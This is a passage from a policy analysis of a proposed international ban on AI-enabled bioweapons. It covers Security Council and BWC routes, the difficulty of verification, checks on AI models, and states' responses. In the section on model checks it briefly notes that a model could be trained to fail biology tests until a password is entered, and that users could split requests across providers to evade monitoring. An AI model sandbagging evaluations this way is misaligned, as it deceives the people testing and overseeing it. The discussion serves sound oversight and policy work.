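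A permanent member could veto an investigation even if the evidence were good. The United States, one of the accused, took part in the vote, and nothing in the BWC prevents an accused permanent member from blocking an inquiry into itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement. This rule arguably covers an investigation under Article VI of the BWC, but Council members have rarely applied it. The United States accuses Russia of violating the BWC and could complain to the Council, but Russia could veto an investigation.

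This is a serious weakness for an agreement on AI. A breach by a small state might lead to an investigation and even sanctions, but one by the United States, China or Russia would not unless the accused government allowed it. Elected members would also have less evidence to consider than in 2022, when the Ukrainian laboratories were at known locations, because a weapons design may exist only as a file. States could agree on a standard of evidence and an outside body to apply it, but they would have to do so before anyone in particular was under suspicion.

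### Routes outside the Council

BWC parties could adopt an understanding on AI at their next Review Conference. This would be the simplest route and would apply to all 189 parties, but it needs consensus and could do little more than clarify Article I and recommend that governments regulate developers.

A protocol, a further treaty attached to the BWC, could create detailed new duties, but only for the states that ratified it. The last attempt, a protocol on checking compliance, collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft after years of negotiation. A protocol on AI would also have to create an institution to run it, because the BWC has no strong central authority, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes in its study of security agreements as possible models for AI.

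A separate treaty would avoid the BWC's consensus rule, because willing states could negotiate it without the others. But the treaty might then include only countries that don't build frontier models. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has dozens of parties, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

A few AI powers could instead make an agreement among themselves. The United States and China could cover most leading developers between them, and they had already discussed notifying each other of AI incidents. They could agree on tests and safeguards without waiting for 187 other governments. But such an agreement wouldn't bind a developer in a third country or the many firms elsewhere that make DNA to order, and excluded states might see it as an attempt to keep useful technology for its members.

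The table compares the routes in their usual form.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | All 15 Council members | Nobody, legally | Criticism |
| Non-binding resolution | Nine Council members, with no veto | Nobody, legally | Criticism, or a stronger resolution later |
| Chapter VII resolution | Nine Council members, with no veto | All UN members, and companies through national law | Sanctions, if the Council votes for them |
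| Review Conference understanding | All BWC parties taking part | BWC parties, as a guide to what the treaty means | Consultations, or a complaint to the Council |
| BWC protocol | Its negotiators, then each state that ratifies | States that ratify | Whatever procedure the protocol creates |
| New treaty | Each state that joins | States that join | Whatever procedure the treaty creates |
| Agreement among AI powers | The powers concerned | Those powers, if they make it legally binding | Withdrawal or retaliation by the others |

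Governments could also combine these routes by negotiating a deal in a small group and then asking the Council to endorse it. The Council did this in 2015 for the nuclear deal that Iran had negotiated with six other countries and the European Union. It could do the same for a deal on AI and biology between the United States and China, since neither would have much reason to veto its own agreement. The Iran deal also shows the limits of an endorsement, since the United States left it in 2018 and could have vetoed any Council penalty for leaving.

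### What Council members can agree on now

Terrorism is one of the easier subjects for the Council because no member openly defends it. On 11 September 2026, twelve days before Amodei spoke, the Council met to mark 25 years since the attacks on the United States. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report, members were set to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense, with disagreements over which groups to name and over new language on technology. Briefers were expected to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms.

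The UN News report doesn't identify the disputed words or the members who objected to them, so it is weak evidence about any particular government. But if members objected to the technology language in a non-binding text, a detailed and binding resolution on AI would surely be harder to agree on.

Only four of the Council's fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, signed an earlier joint statement on AI and international security, issued on 31 December 2025. It promised continued attention to the subject but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes the statement's caution to divisions among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation says a new Council body for AI would need a consensus among the permanent members that doesn't exist, and recommends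 adapting the tools the Council already has.

Resolution 1540 is the obvious tool to adapt. At the March 2026 briefing on it, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said people could misuse AI, gene editing and synthetic biology for proliferation, and asked for global rules to govern these technologies. China Daily's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) also reports that Fu opposed the abuse of export controls in the name of non-proliferation. China might therefore accept a duty to test and secure models more readily than a rule that let the United States decide which Chinese scientists could use them.

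Governments that want to try could work towards December 2027, the deadline for the 1540 Committee's comprehensive review of the resolution and about when the BWC Review Conference is due. The Committee can't change states' duties through the review, but it could recommend that the Council do so. The review would also give the many governments without a Council seat a chance to comment on a draft before it bound them.

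## Whether anyone could check compliance

Amodei's second proposal to the Security Council was a system for checking that states keep their commitments on AI. For biological weapons, it would have to establish that a state has no weapons programme, that a developer's model doesn't give dangerous help, and that users aren't seeking it. Each of these requires different evidence, held by different people.

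| What needs checking | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A state has no weapons programme | Purchases, staff records, laboratory samples, military plans | The state itself, and perhaps foreign intelligence agencies |
| A developer's model doesn't give dangerous help | Test results with and without safeguards | The developer |
| Users aren't seeking dangerous help | Conversations, account details, DNA orders | AI companies and DNA suppliers, or nobody if the model runs on the user's own computer |

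A government could have a weapons programme without using chatbots, and a model's ability to give dangerous answers doesn't prove that anyone has asked for them.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually takes a large industrial plant to make. Inspectors can measure this material and check whether any is missing. This method is much less useful for biological weapons, because many pathogens occur in nature or are kept in hospital freezers, and a laboratory can grow a large batch from a few cells. A state could destroy its whole stock the day before an inspection and start again after the inspectors left.

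The equipment isn't much evidence either, because the same machines can make a treatment or a weapon. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that this is why some experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible.

A weapons laboratory can also be small. In 1999 and 2000, in a test called Project Bacchus, the Pentagon built a germ-production plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether someone could do so unnoticed. The team ran the plant with harmless bacteria and attracted no attention.

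After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider rights than any treaty is likely to give, but they still struggled, and Iraq didn't admit to making biological weapons until 1995. Much of the evidence that forced the admission came from trade records. These showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed.

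The Soviet Union had joined the BWC but hid its programme for longer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about that explanation until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

AI could make such programmes harder to find. The clues in Iraq were physical, and large programmes also employ many people, some of whom eventually talk. If a state can do more of the work on a computer, with fewer specialists and failed experiments, it will leave less physical evidence and have fewer people who might talk. It would still have to make and test the weapon, so inspectors would still have some chance of finding the programme.

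### Why the BWC has no inspectors

The BWC's negotiators left out inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed and Western governments did not think important enough to insist on. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council under Article VI, a process whose weaknesses Russia's 2022 complaint exposed. The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons created an organisation with its own inspectors. The BWC has only an Implementation Support Unit with three permanent staff and one temporary member, none of whom are inspectors.

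BWC parties also exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research and vaccine factories. CBW Events (2025) counted 117 reports for 2025 by that December, the sixth record total in a row, but nearly four in ten parties had not submitted one. The reports help honest governments reassure one another, but a government can leave out a laboratory because no one has the authority to go and check.

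The Iraqi and Soviet programmes persuaded many governments that this wasn't enough. A United Nations paper from a special conference in 1994 records general support for a legally binding instrument covering all relevant activities and facilities. It identifies declarations, visits, inspections and investigations as important elements. Negotiators spent the next six years on a protocol to the BWC. Under their draft, states would have declared their most relevant sites, an international organisation would have visited some of them, and a state could have requested an investigation of another state.

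In July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not support the draft. He argued that it would do little to deter or detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials also feared that it would weaken export controls. The other delegations did not continue without the United States, and the talks collapsed.

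Each American objection was reasonable, but together they were hard to satisfy. Inspectors who see only what a company is happy to show them will miss a competent weapons programme, but full access would expose trade and defence secrets. Supporters of the protocol replied that it didn't have to catch every cheat. They argued that having to declare its laboratories and explain them to visitors would give a cheating state more lies to keep consistent, making a hidden programme riskier to run.

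### The Working Group

Verification returned to the BWC's agenda in December 2022, when the parties created a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. Longterm Wiki's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* summarises an analysis of the choice the group faced between a traditional binding agreement with compulsory inspections and a flexible system that states could opt into. An opt-in system would be quicker to set up and could give willing states practice, but the states most in need of inspection would be the least likely to join.

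The BWC Working Group's draft report of October 2025 postponed this choice by recommending another group to work solely on compliance and verification. The new group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site inspections, remote checks, ways to investigate accusations quickly, and perhaps a permanent organisation. Its methods would have to produce "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance" without harming national security, intellectual property or economic development. Much the same demands had proved hard to reconcile in 2001.

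This plan would be slow even if everyone agreed to it. Under the draft, the new group would report to the Review Conference after next, due in 2032, unless the parties call a special conference sooner. The draft also encourages states to test verification methods with companies in the meantime. These trials would at least show how much an inspector could learn without seeing trade secrets.

The Working Group's other important proposal is a permanent system of scientific advice. A review group would examine new science relevant to the treaty, and a smaller committee of experts, serving as individuals rather than government representatives, would prepare reports. In August 2026, delegates agreed that the system would report to the parties every year and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects. A group on AI could give governments a shared account of what models can do in biology,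 though it couldn't inspect anything. Governments now rely heavily on the companies and a few national institutes for this information. The draft would raise the Implementation Support Unit's staff to seven, partly to run this system. NTI points out that new bodies will matter only if states fund them and support them politically.

Agreement has come slowly because the group works by consensus. Its December 2025 session got as far as page 21 of a 29-page draft, according to CBW Events (2025), and the parties had to schedule more meetings for 2026. By the August session, most delegations broadly supported the text, and Iran and Russia were the two that had objected at recent meetings. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, while India wanted any checks to apply equally to all parties.

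On 21 August the Netherlands offered a compromise on what the new verification group would discuss. Its three paragraphs are modelled on Article I of the BWC and cover prohibited activities, agents and toxins with their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the Dutch delegate said the text avoided prescribing too much about what the experts should discuss, and the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, declared it agreed. Since an AI model probably isn't equipment in the sense of Article I, a group that kept strictly to those headings could work for years without discussing models. But the October 2025 draft would also let the group consider new technologies that affect verification, which would give it a way to discuss AI.

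By the end of August, delegates had accepted 93.5% of the text, formally or in informal talks, though any of them could still withdraw if the full report failed. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told the group he remained optimistic, but warned that without a final agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events finds it hard to see what the 2027 Review Conference could achieve in that case. Some delegates have privately wondered about working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That might improve investigations of suspected attacks, but the Protocol bans only use in war, so it would be a poor basis for checking whether anyone was developing a weapon with AI.

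UNODA scheduled the last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. It opened without an agreed report, and Hürriyet Daily News describes "a path towards strengthening compliance and verification" as still under discussion. The UN secretary-general urged the delegates to reach consensus that week. If they did, the BWC would have a plan for negotiating about verification, but inspections would still be years away.

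### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, exactly a year before Amodei spoke to the Security Council, President Trump announced a more ambitious plan to the UN General Assembly. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise was surprising because the United States had resisted verification proposals since 2001. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

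Trump didn't explain how the system would work. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, found that he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons and that neither the White House nor the State Department had published a plan.

In her October 2025 statement, Lentzos suggested that AI could look for patterns in research and production, pick out anomalies in large datasets, and help analyse public sources. An AI system might compare a country's yearly report with its scientists' papers, its patents and its imports, and flag a laboratory that the report left out. People can do this now, but there are few of them, and the documents are in many languages.

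Lentzos also warned that AI could supplement the human and institutional parts of verification but not replace them. A suspicious import could have an innocent explanation, and somebody would still need permission to visit and ask. Fluegel found both strong scepticism and enthusiasm among experts, but no one who thought AI alone could fill the gap in verification. He advised the experts to treat Trump's remark as a political opening, and suggested that the administration might put more effort into the BWC if that helped to export American AI.

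Like human analysts, AI would also have few examples to learn from. Only a handful of biological weapons programmes are well documented, and most of them are decades old. A system trained on them might look for huge Soviet-style factories and overlook a small modern laboratory. And "everyone can trust" is a demanding standard. Russia and China would have good reason to doubt an American model's findings unless they could examine it, but examining it would teach them how to evade detection.

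Rarity is a problem for even an excellent system, as it is for a chatbot's filter. Suppose the world has 20,000 biological laboratories and factories, of which four secretly work on weapons. An AI system correctly flags 90% of the guilty sites and wrongly flags only 2% of the innocent ones. All these figures are invented, and they are probably generous to the system. It would flag:

- 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 guilty sites
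- 19,996 × 0.02 = about 400 innocent sites

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged sites would be violating the ban. A team inspecting 40 sites a year would need ten years to get through the list, and each inspection would involve telling a government it was under suspicion. For half of the flagged sites to be violating the ban, the system could flag no more than about one in 5,500 compliant sites.

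A further check would help a great deal if it were independent. If analysts put all the flagged sites through another, equally accurate test that relied on completely different evidence, an average of 3.2 guilty sites and 8 innocent ones would remain, few enough to inspect. But real checks are seldom independent. A vaccine factory that looks suspicious because it buys a lot of growth medium will probably also look suspicious on a satellite image, for the same innocent reason. Each extra check also misses some guilty sites, and with the extra test above, the system would have missed nearly one in five overall.

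This arithmetic supports using AI to decide where people should look, but a government could not treat a flag as proof. It also explains why Lentzos wants several layers of checks, beginning with declarations and consultations, followed by site visits when necessary. She cites research from VERTIC, a British verification organisation, and King's College London that concluded no single measure can ensure compliance.

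The American follow-up has so far been modest. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event during the BWC meetings in Geneva. He proposed using AI to help states fill in their yearly reports, flag troubling research, monitor supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He raised verification in his last paragraph, without referring to AI. When an NGO representative asked how to ensure that AI-assisted verification worked and kept people's confidence, the officials avoided the question, according to The Trench.

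There is little sign of progress since then. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, an incomplete catalogue of the group's documents, lists no American working paper from mid-December 2024 to late August 2026. DiNanno's suggestions would improve the existing system, but they don't amount to the enforcement that Trump promised.

### Checks on AI models

A treaty on AI could also require checks on the models. This would be easier in one respect, because only a few companies build the most capable models and their governments know who they are. The possible methods are shared evaluations, outside assessors, user monitoring and incident reports.

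In a shared evaluation, two or more governments test a model with the same questions and compare the results. The British and American AI safety institutes did this in 2024, when they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its abilities in biology, before its release. Allies can share such tests fairly easily, but it would be harder for the United States and China, because a good test of dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge and the questions reveal what a government is most worried about. If the testers published the questions, developers could train a model on the answers or train it to answer incorrectly.

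The tested model must also be the one people use. A developer can prove that two copies of a model's weights are identical by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. But the hash doesn't cover the filters, instructions and software tools that a company adds around the model, which can make the same weights much safer or much more dangerous. Fable and Mythos, for instance, would have the same hash. A cheating government could also train its model to fail biology questions until the user entered a password, and ordinary testing might never discover this. Even without cheating, a test score is only indirect evidence of uplift, as the laboratory trials showed.

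If a developer gave outside assessors access, they could test the model without its safeguards, read its training records and question the staff. They would be better placed than a foreign ministry to notice if the company had left out an awkward result. A treaty could make such assessments compulsory.

But assessors see only what the company shows them, and an international team would revive the argument that defeated the protocol in 2001. Neither American nor Chinese companies would happily let an official from the other country examine their models' weights. Instead, the model could stay on the developer's computers while foreign assessors submit questions and a trusted local team reports the scores. The assessors would then have to trust the local team, and they would learn only about the model they had asked to test, so a developer could hide another one.

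Monitoring users is the only one of these methods aimed at finding people who want a weapon. A company can scan conversations automatically, have staff review the worrying ones and compare accounts that seem connected. Anthropic found the bird flu and chikungunya work this way, and no test of the model would have revealed either case.

However, a company sees only its own service. A careful user could divide a project among several companies so that no single conversation looked dangerous, or work through a reseller that hides the customer's identity. A weapons project could also last years, while Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for only 30 days by default, so investigators who arrived late might find only the conversations someone had already judged suspicious. Keeping all records longer would help them but also create a huge store of private conversations and unpublished science that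 spies and thieves would want. Governments would also have to decide when a company could show a foreign state what one of its citizens had asked.

Incident reports would let states learn from one another's failures. A company that discovered its filters had missed a request for weapons help could warn other developers, who could then look for similar requests. But a company can report only what it notices, so a year without reports might mean that nothing happened or that nobody was looking. Governments also have a reason to stay silent if an incident would embarrass a national company or expose an intelligence source.

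A report is of little use unless governments have already agreed how to respond to it. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that AI biosecurity needs more than voluntary safeguards and should have clear triggers for action before a crisis. For example, an agreement could require developers to pause work on any model that crossed a set test threshold until an outside body had reviewed it. Otherwise each government would decide how to respond only after a worrying result, while its own companies asked for leniency.

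Most of these checks don't work on open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded a model, no company can read the conversations, update the filters or count the copies. Assessors can still test the published version, and anyone can help, which is an advantage over a secret model. But those tests don't cover changes that other people make later. The last useful check is a worst-case test before release, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

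Secret state systems are an even larger gap. A government could download an open-weight model, train it further on results from its own defence laboratories and run it on a network with no outside connection. The system would have no outside assessor, no company monitoring its users and nobody to report an incident. Watching data centres might reveal the training of a very large general-purpose model, because such centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. But it would be a poor way to find a specialised biological model, which needs far less computing power.

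Model-side checks would therefore work best on private companies that are already fairly open, and worst on the state programmes the BWC was written to prevent. They could stop a terrorist from getting help from a commercial model, which may be the more likely danger. But a government that wanted assurance about another state's weapons would still have to rely largely on intelligence, laboratory visits and people willing to talk.

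### Would an agreement be worth having without verification?

Lewis doubts that governments could reach a meaningful agreement at all. In his August 2026 article, he recalls that American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and lived through the Cuban missile crisis. Those experiences gave them a shared sense of danger, and they agreed that they had to act. He sees no such understanding on AI. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear. One country's export controls can't replace an agreement, and technical safeguards still need governments' consent.

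Lewis also thinks that each extra participant makes a deal less likely, so the UN is the wrong place to start. He thinks company leaders should not take part as the equals of states, because their presence would risk "turning negotiations into seminars". Lewis wrote this before Amodei's speech, but it applies fairly well to a chief executive proposing an agreement that all countries could support. He thinks China has to be included, but that it might join the talks mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in negotiations on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that covered American weapons and not its own.

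Lewis argues that outsiders can't learn much from a distance without the suspected state's cooperation. He cites the pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. The example shows how badly remote evidence can mislead, although Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological and the American accusation was about an ingredient for nerve gas.

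Lewis's account of the threat is less convincing. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but so unpredictable that they may infect the attacker, and that hardly anyone has used them. This leaves out Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the American anthrax letters of 2001. The fear of infecting its own side may restrain a government, but it would do much less to restrain terrorists who expected to die anyway. China has also been less silent than he suggests, since its ambassador asked the Security Council in March for global rules on the misuse of AI and biology. But asking for rules doesn't mean China would accept foreign assessors, so Lewis may still be right about how such talks would end.

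The best reply to him is that an agreement can be useful before anyone can verify it. Prosecution is the clearest example, because inspectors visit by invitation, while police can get a warrant, seize a suspect's computer and order an AI company to hand over conversations. If an agreement led more countries to make it a crime to design a pathogen for an attack, their courts could use this evidence without an international inspectorate. These countries could also extradite suspects more easily, because many extradition treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries.

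An agreed rule would also help governments control exports. A state that refuses to supply a model or a DNA printer to a suspicious buyer can appear to be protecting its own industry. If both countries had accepted the same rule, the refusal would be easier to defend, and the supplier's competitors abroad would have less excuse to make the sale. After an attack, the rule would give other states common grounds for a response once they had identified who was responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats such attribution as a form of deterrence. It could discourage a government that expected to escape inspection but feared that investigators would trace an outbreak back to it.

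Verification can also come later. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 with no means of checking, and nearly seventy years passed before states agreed on a treaty with inspectors. It is much easier to negotiate checks on a promise states have already made. But the BWC is an equally good counterexample. It still has no inspectors more than fifty years after it entered into force, and the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after joining. CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit for biological weapons never becoming widespread. This is plausible but hard to prove, since the weapons' military drawbacks also put governments off.

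How much states need verification depends on what they are giving up. A BWC party gives up almost nothing by promising not to use AI for biological weapons, even if a rival cheats. But states that obeyed a limit on model capabilities could lose medicines and business to a rival that only pretended to comply, so they would be foolish to accept one without strong checks. Lewis's objection is therefore much more damaging to a capability limit than to the narrow promise Amodei suggested as a start.

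## How Council members responded

Searches found no reply from any Council member to Amodei's suggestion of a ban on AI-enabled bioweapons. France spoke about biological risk in general terms, and the other governments whose remarks appeared in the press discussed who should govern AI and how.

This doesn't show that the members supported or rejected the idea. Ministers at such meetings usually read prepared statements, so few could have answered a proposal they were hearing for the first time. News reports also reduce a speech of several minutes to a sentence or two, and could easily have left out a remark about biological weapons.

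The reports cover the five permanent members and Liberia. Searches found no statements from the other nine members (Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia), so any count of likely votes would be a guess.

### What the six governments said

France came closest to the subject when it argued that AI widens access to dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise, but it wanted a much broader remedy than a weapons ban. Borenstein and Peltz report that Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. He also said that AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to 尚 and 谭. He urged states to write common rules within the UN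 and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. A ban on AI-enabled bioweapons would fit easily into that programme, but the reports don't show Barrot asking for one.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave the company executives the warmest reception. He told the Council that the executives were warning governments not to leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". Britain will chair the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027, and Miliband promised to make control of AI central to its discussions and to seek a single set of global standards for safe development. He also wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to be better prepared for AI accidents. His standards could include tests for biological dangers, but in the reported remarks he did not promise such tests or mention Amodei's example.

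Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on the speech, reports that he also said the United States was committed to dialogue and was taking its own steps to make AI development safe. But he warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

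China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned major powers against using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He called AI a shared asset for humanity, asked for more open-source cooperation and said technology companies should submit to public regulation and oversight. In 尚 and 谭's summary, Fu gave development and security equal weight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That is a weaker commitment than France's, because a government can accept oversight in principle and still reject any inspector proposed.

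Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI required, first of all, human control over what it did. He wanted each state to set those controls itself. He thought international dialogue should include everyone, proceed by consensus and take place between governments.

Liberia made the strongest reported case for early action by the Council. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences. He argued that any technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability fell within its remit, but warned against regulating AI too much as well as too little. The dangers he singled out were cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, though his reasoning would also suit a ban on AI-enabled bioweapons, which nobody is known to have used yet. The evidence for Brown's remarks is slightly weaker than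 for the others because The News International is the only source for them here. Its article may combine the meeting with another UN event, since it quotes people who were not among the four briefers, including the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

Earlier conduct gives some clues to the positions of members whose statements are missing. Denmark and Greece signed a joint statement in December 2025 that recognised significant risks from irresponsible uses of AI, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Denmark, Greece and Latvia also belong to the European Union, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks, so a duty to prevent misuse would require little new of them. Pakistan, which insisted in 2004 that the Council could not legislate for the world, might support a ban but object to the Council imposing it.

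### Does the American objection cover a weapons ban?

The American position matters most for the proposal, because the United States can veto a resolution and is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That position had been hardening for months. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and recommended partnerships among free-market economies. Trump went further in September, the day before Amodei spoke, saying the United States would reject efforts to control the technology, as reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

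Read literally, Kratsios's objection would not apply to a promise not to use AI for biological weapons. Such a promise would need no new institution and would not slow AI development, because no American company has a lawful business making these weapons. Helberg's word "primarily" also leaves room for some restrictions.

The administration's behaviour a year earlier supports this reading. The day after Trump pledged to use AI to help enforce the BWC, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. The administration evidently saw no contradiction between enforcing a ban on biological weapons and refusing to let international bodies govern AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it had also told officials to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones, and had called for better screening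 of DNA orders. The administration therefore accepts that AI could help someone make a biological weapon and that governments should act on that risk.

But Kratsios's warning about dialogue that might "drift" could apply even to a harmless first step, because it concerns where small steps lead. Amodei presented the narrow agreements as a start, with verification and common testing standards to follow. An American official who feared drift could therefore call the bioweapons promise the first stage of the global system the United States had rejected. Supporters could answer by separating the promise from the rest of the programme. They would then lose the verification that was supposed to make the promise credible, although a promise this narrow needs it less.

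The objection is stronger against more demanding versions of the ban. A duty to prevent misuse would subject American developers to international requirements, which the administration might refuse even if it imposed similar ones at home. A capability limit would directly "constrain" development and would also worry officials who see AI as a race with China. The United States could therefore support a ban on use and veto the other versions without contradicting anything Kratsios said.

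Third, Washington might agree with the rule but object to adopting it through the Security Council. It could prefer a statement by the BWC parties, a bilateral deal with China or a declaration among its partners. Only the BWC statement would include nearly all countries.

### What Russia and China might accept

*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. Reuters also describes the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. The White House looked isolated among the governments quoted from the meeting on the seriousness of AI risk, but less so on the question of institutions, because Russia also wanted individual states to set controls. A consensus rule would let Russia block anything it disliked.

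The table shows how well each power's general statements probably fit each of the four possible bans. These are inferences, because none of the three governments is known to have commented on any of the bans.

| Version of the ban | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Outside the literal objection | Fits its call for shared rules | Fits, if governments agree on it by consensus |
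| Duty to prevent | Likely to object to international duties for its companies | Fits public oversight of companies | Fits, if each state chooses its own measures |
| Capability limit | Conflicts with its refusal to constrain development | Could conflict with its support for open-source AI | Conflicts, if an international body sets the limit |
| Supply controls | Could accept checks on DNA orders, which it supports at home | Likely to object if the checks restrict exports to China | Fits, if each state runs its own checks |

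China has spoken favorably of a duty on companies, but much less favorably of limits on access. Fu's call for open-source cooperation would be hard to combine with a rule against publicly releasing the strongest biological models. His complaint about hegemony also resembles China's objection in March to the abuse of export controls. Beijing could therefore support a ban on the weapons themselves but resist one that let American companies or officials decide which scientists could use a model. China also supports UN oversight, but in these accounts it hasn't said that foreign assessors could examine Chinese models.

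Russia insists on national control and consensus, which is compatible with how the BWC already works. It has also been open to new agreements in this field, and in 2016 it proposed a convention against chemical and biological terrorism. It could accept a short ban that governments negotiate and each state enforces itself. But its insistence on national control would rule out much of what Amodei wanted next, because a testing system in which foreign or independent experts judged Russian models would take decisions away from the Russian state.

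Russia would probably also use any negotiation to repeat its accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, which the Council declined to investigate in 2022. The United States would respond by accusing Russia of violating the BWC. Even if both governments sincerely favoured the new rule, they could still fail to agree on a preamble describing current compliance.

### Could every country support the agreement?

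Amodei's premise is plausible for the promise alone, since fourteen of the Council's fifteen members are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and the other, Somalia, has signed but not ratified it.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain. It named biotechnology as one of the fields in which the signatories were especially concerned about the risks of frontier AI. The United States, China, Britain and France signed, as did Israel, which is outside the BWC. Russia did not. The declaration contained no ban, and the American government has changed since then, but it shows that the United States and China were once able to agree on a statement about AI and biology.

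Joe Biden and Xi reached an even narrower understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the best precedent for what Amodei called a narrow agreement. It covered one use of AI with one kind of weapon, created no institution, and required neither country to give up anything it was known to want. It also had only two participants and no way to verify compliance.

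The record of wider agreements is less encouraging. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea voted against a nonbinding General Assembly resolution on military uses of AI that most states supported. Earlier that year, Russia vetoed the Security Council resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit. In both cases, a government that could have accepted the basic principle still had reasons to reject the text. It might distrust the sponsor, want a broader rule, or fear setting a precedent.

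An agreement on AI and biological weapons could fail in the same way. France and China might want it to affirm a central UN role in governing AI, which the United States would refuse. The United States might want it to praise export controls, which China would refuse. To keep every government's support, the drafters would have to word the introduction as strictly as the promise itself, leaving out nearly everything that states have been saying about AI in general.

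A Council resolution requires much less than support from all countries, and even a consensus among the BWC parties would not quite include every country. Amodei's premise is therefore most convincing as a claim about what governments believe. No government has circulated a draft, so nobody has yet tested what governments would sign.

In the General Assembly's general debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with only five delegations that mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. These mentions don't establish support for a ban, because they come from governments that want more access to AI as well as those that want more control over it. Trump also discussed AI in his speech, while attacking regulation.

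### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

The most concrete diplomacy that month was between the United States and China, on the notification mechanism for AI incidents affecting national security that Bessent had mentioned before Xi's state visit. The Center on International Cooperation later referred to "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

Neither Bessent's reported description nor that phrase mentions biology, and searches found no published text that would settle the matter. Incidents affecting national security could include some biological cases. If an American company discovered that its model had given a terrorist group useful help with a pathogen, the danger would also concern China. But the public discussion in September was mostly about agents that broke into computer systems, so officials may have had only cyber incidents in mind.

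Even if the arrangement covers biology, it would only require the two governments to notify each other after something had gone wrong, whereas Amodei suggested a ban. A government would also hesitate to tell its main rival that a domestic company's model could help make a weapon, since the warning might reveal how to get the same help. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how much technical detail to share and how soon.

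The arrangement could still make a later ban easier to negotiate, because it would give officials in both countries people to call and some practice describing AI dangers to each other. There is an encouraging but limited parallel from the Cold War. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, and eight months later they signed their first limits on those weapons. However, the talks on limits had begun in 1969, and the notification agreement came out of them. No comparable talks between the United States and China on AI and biological weapons are publicly known.

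### What had happened by December 2026
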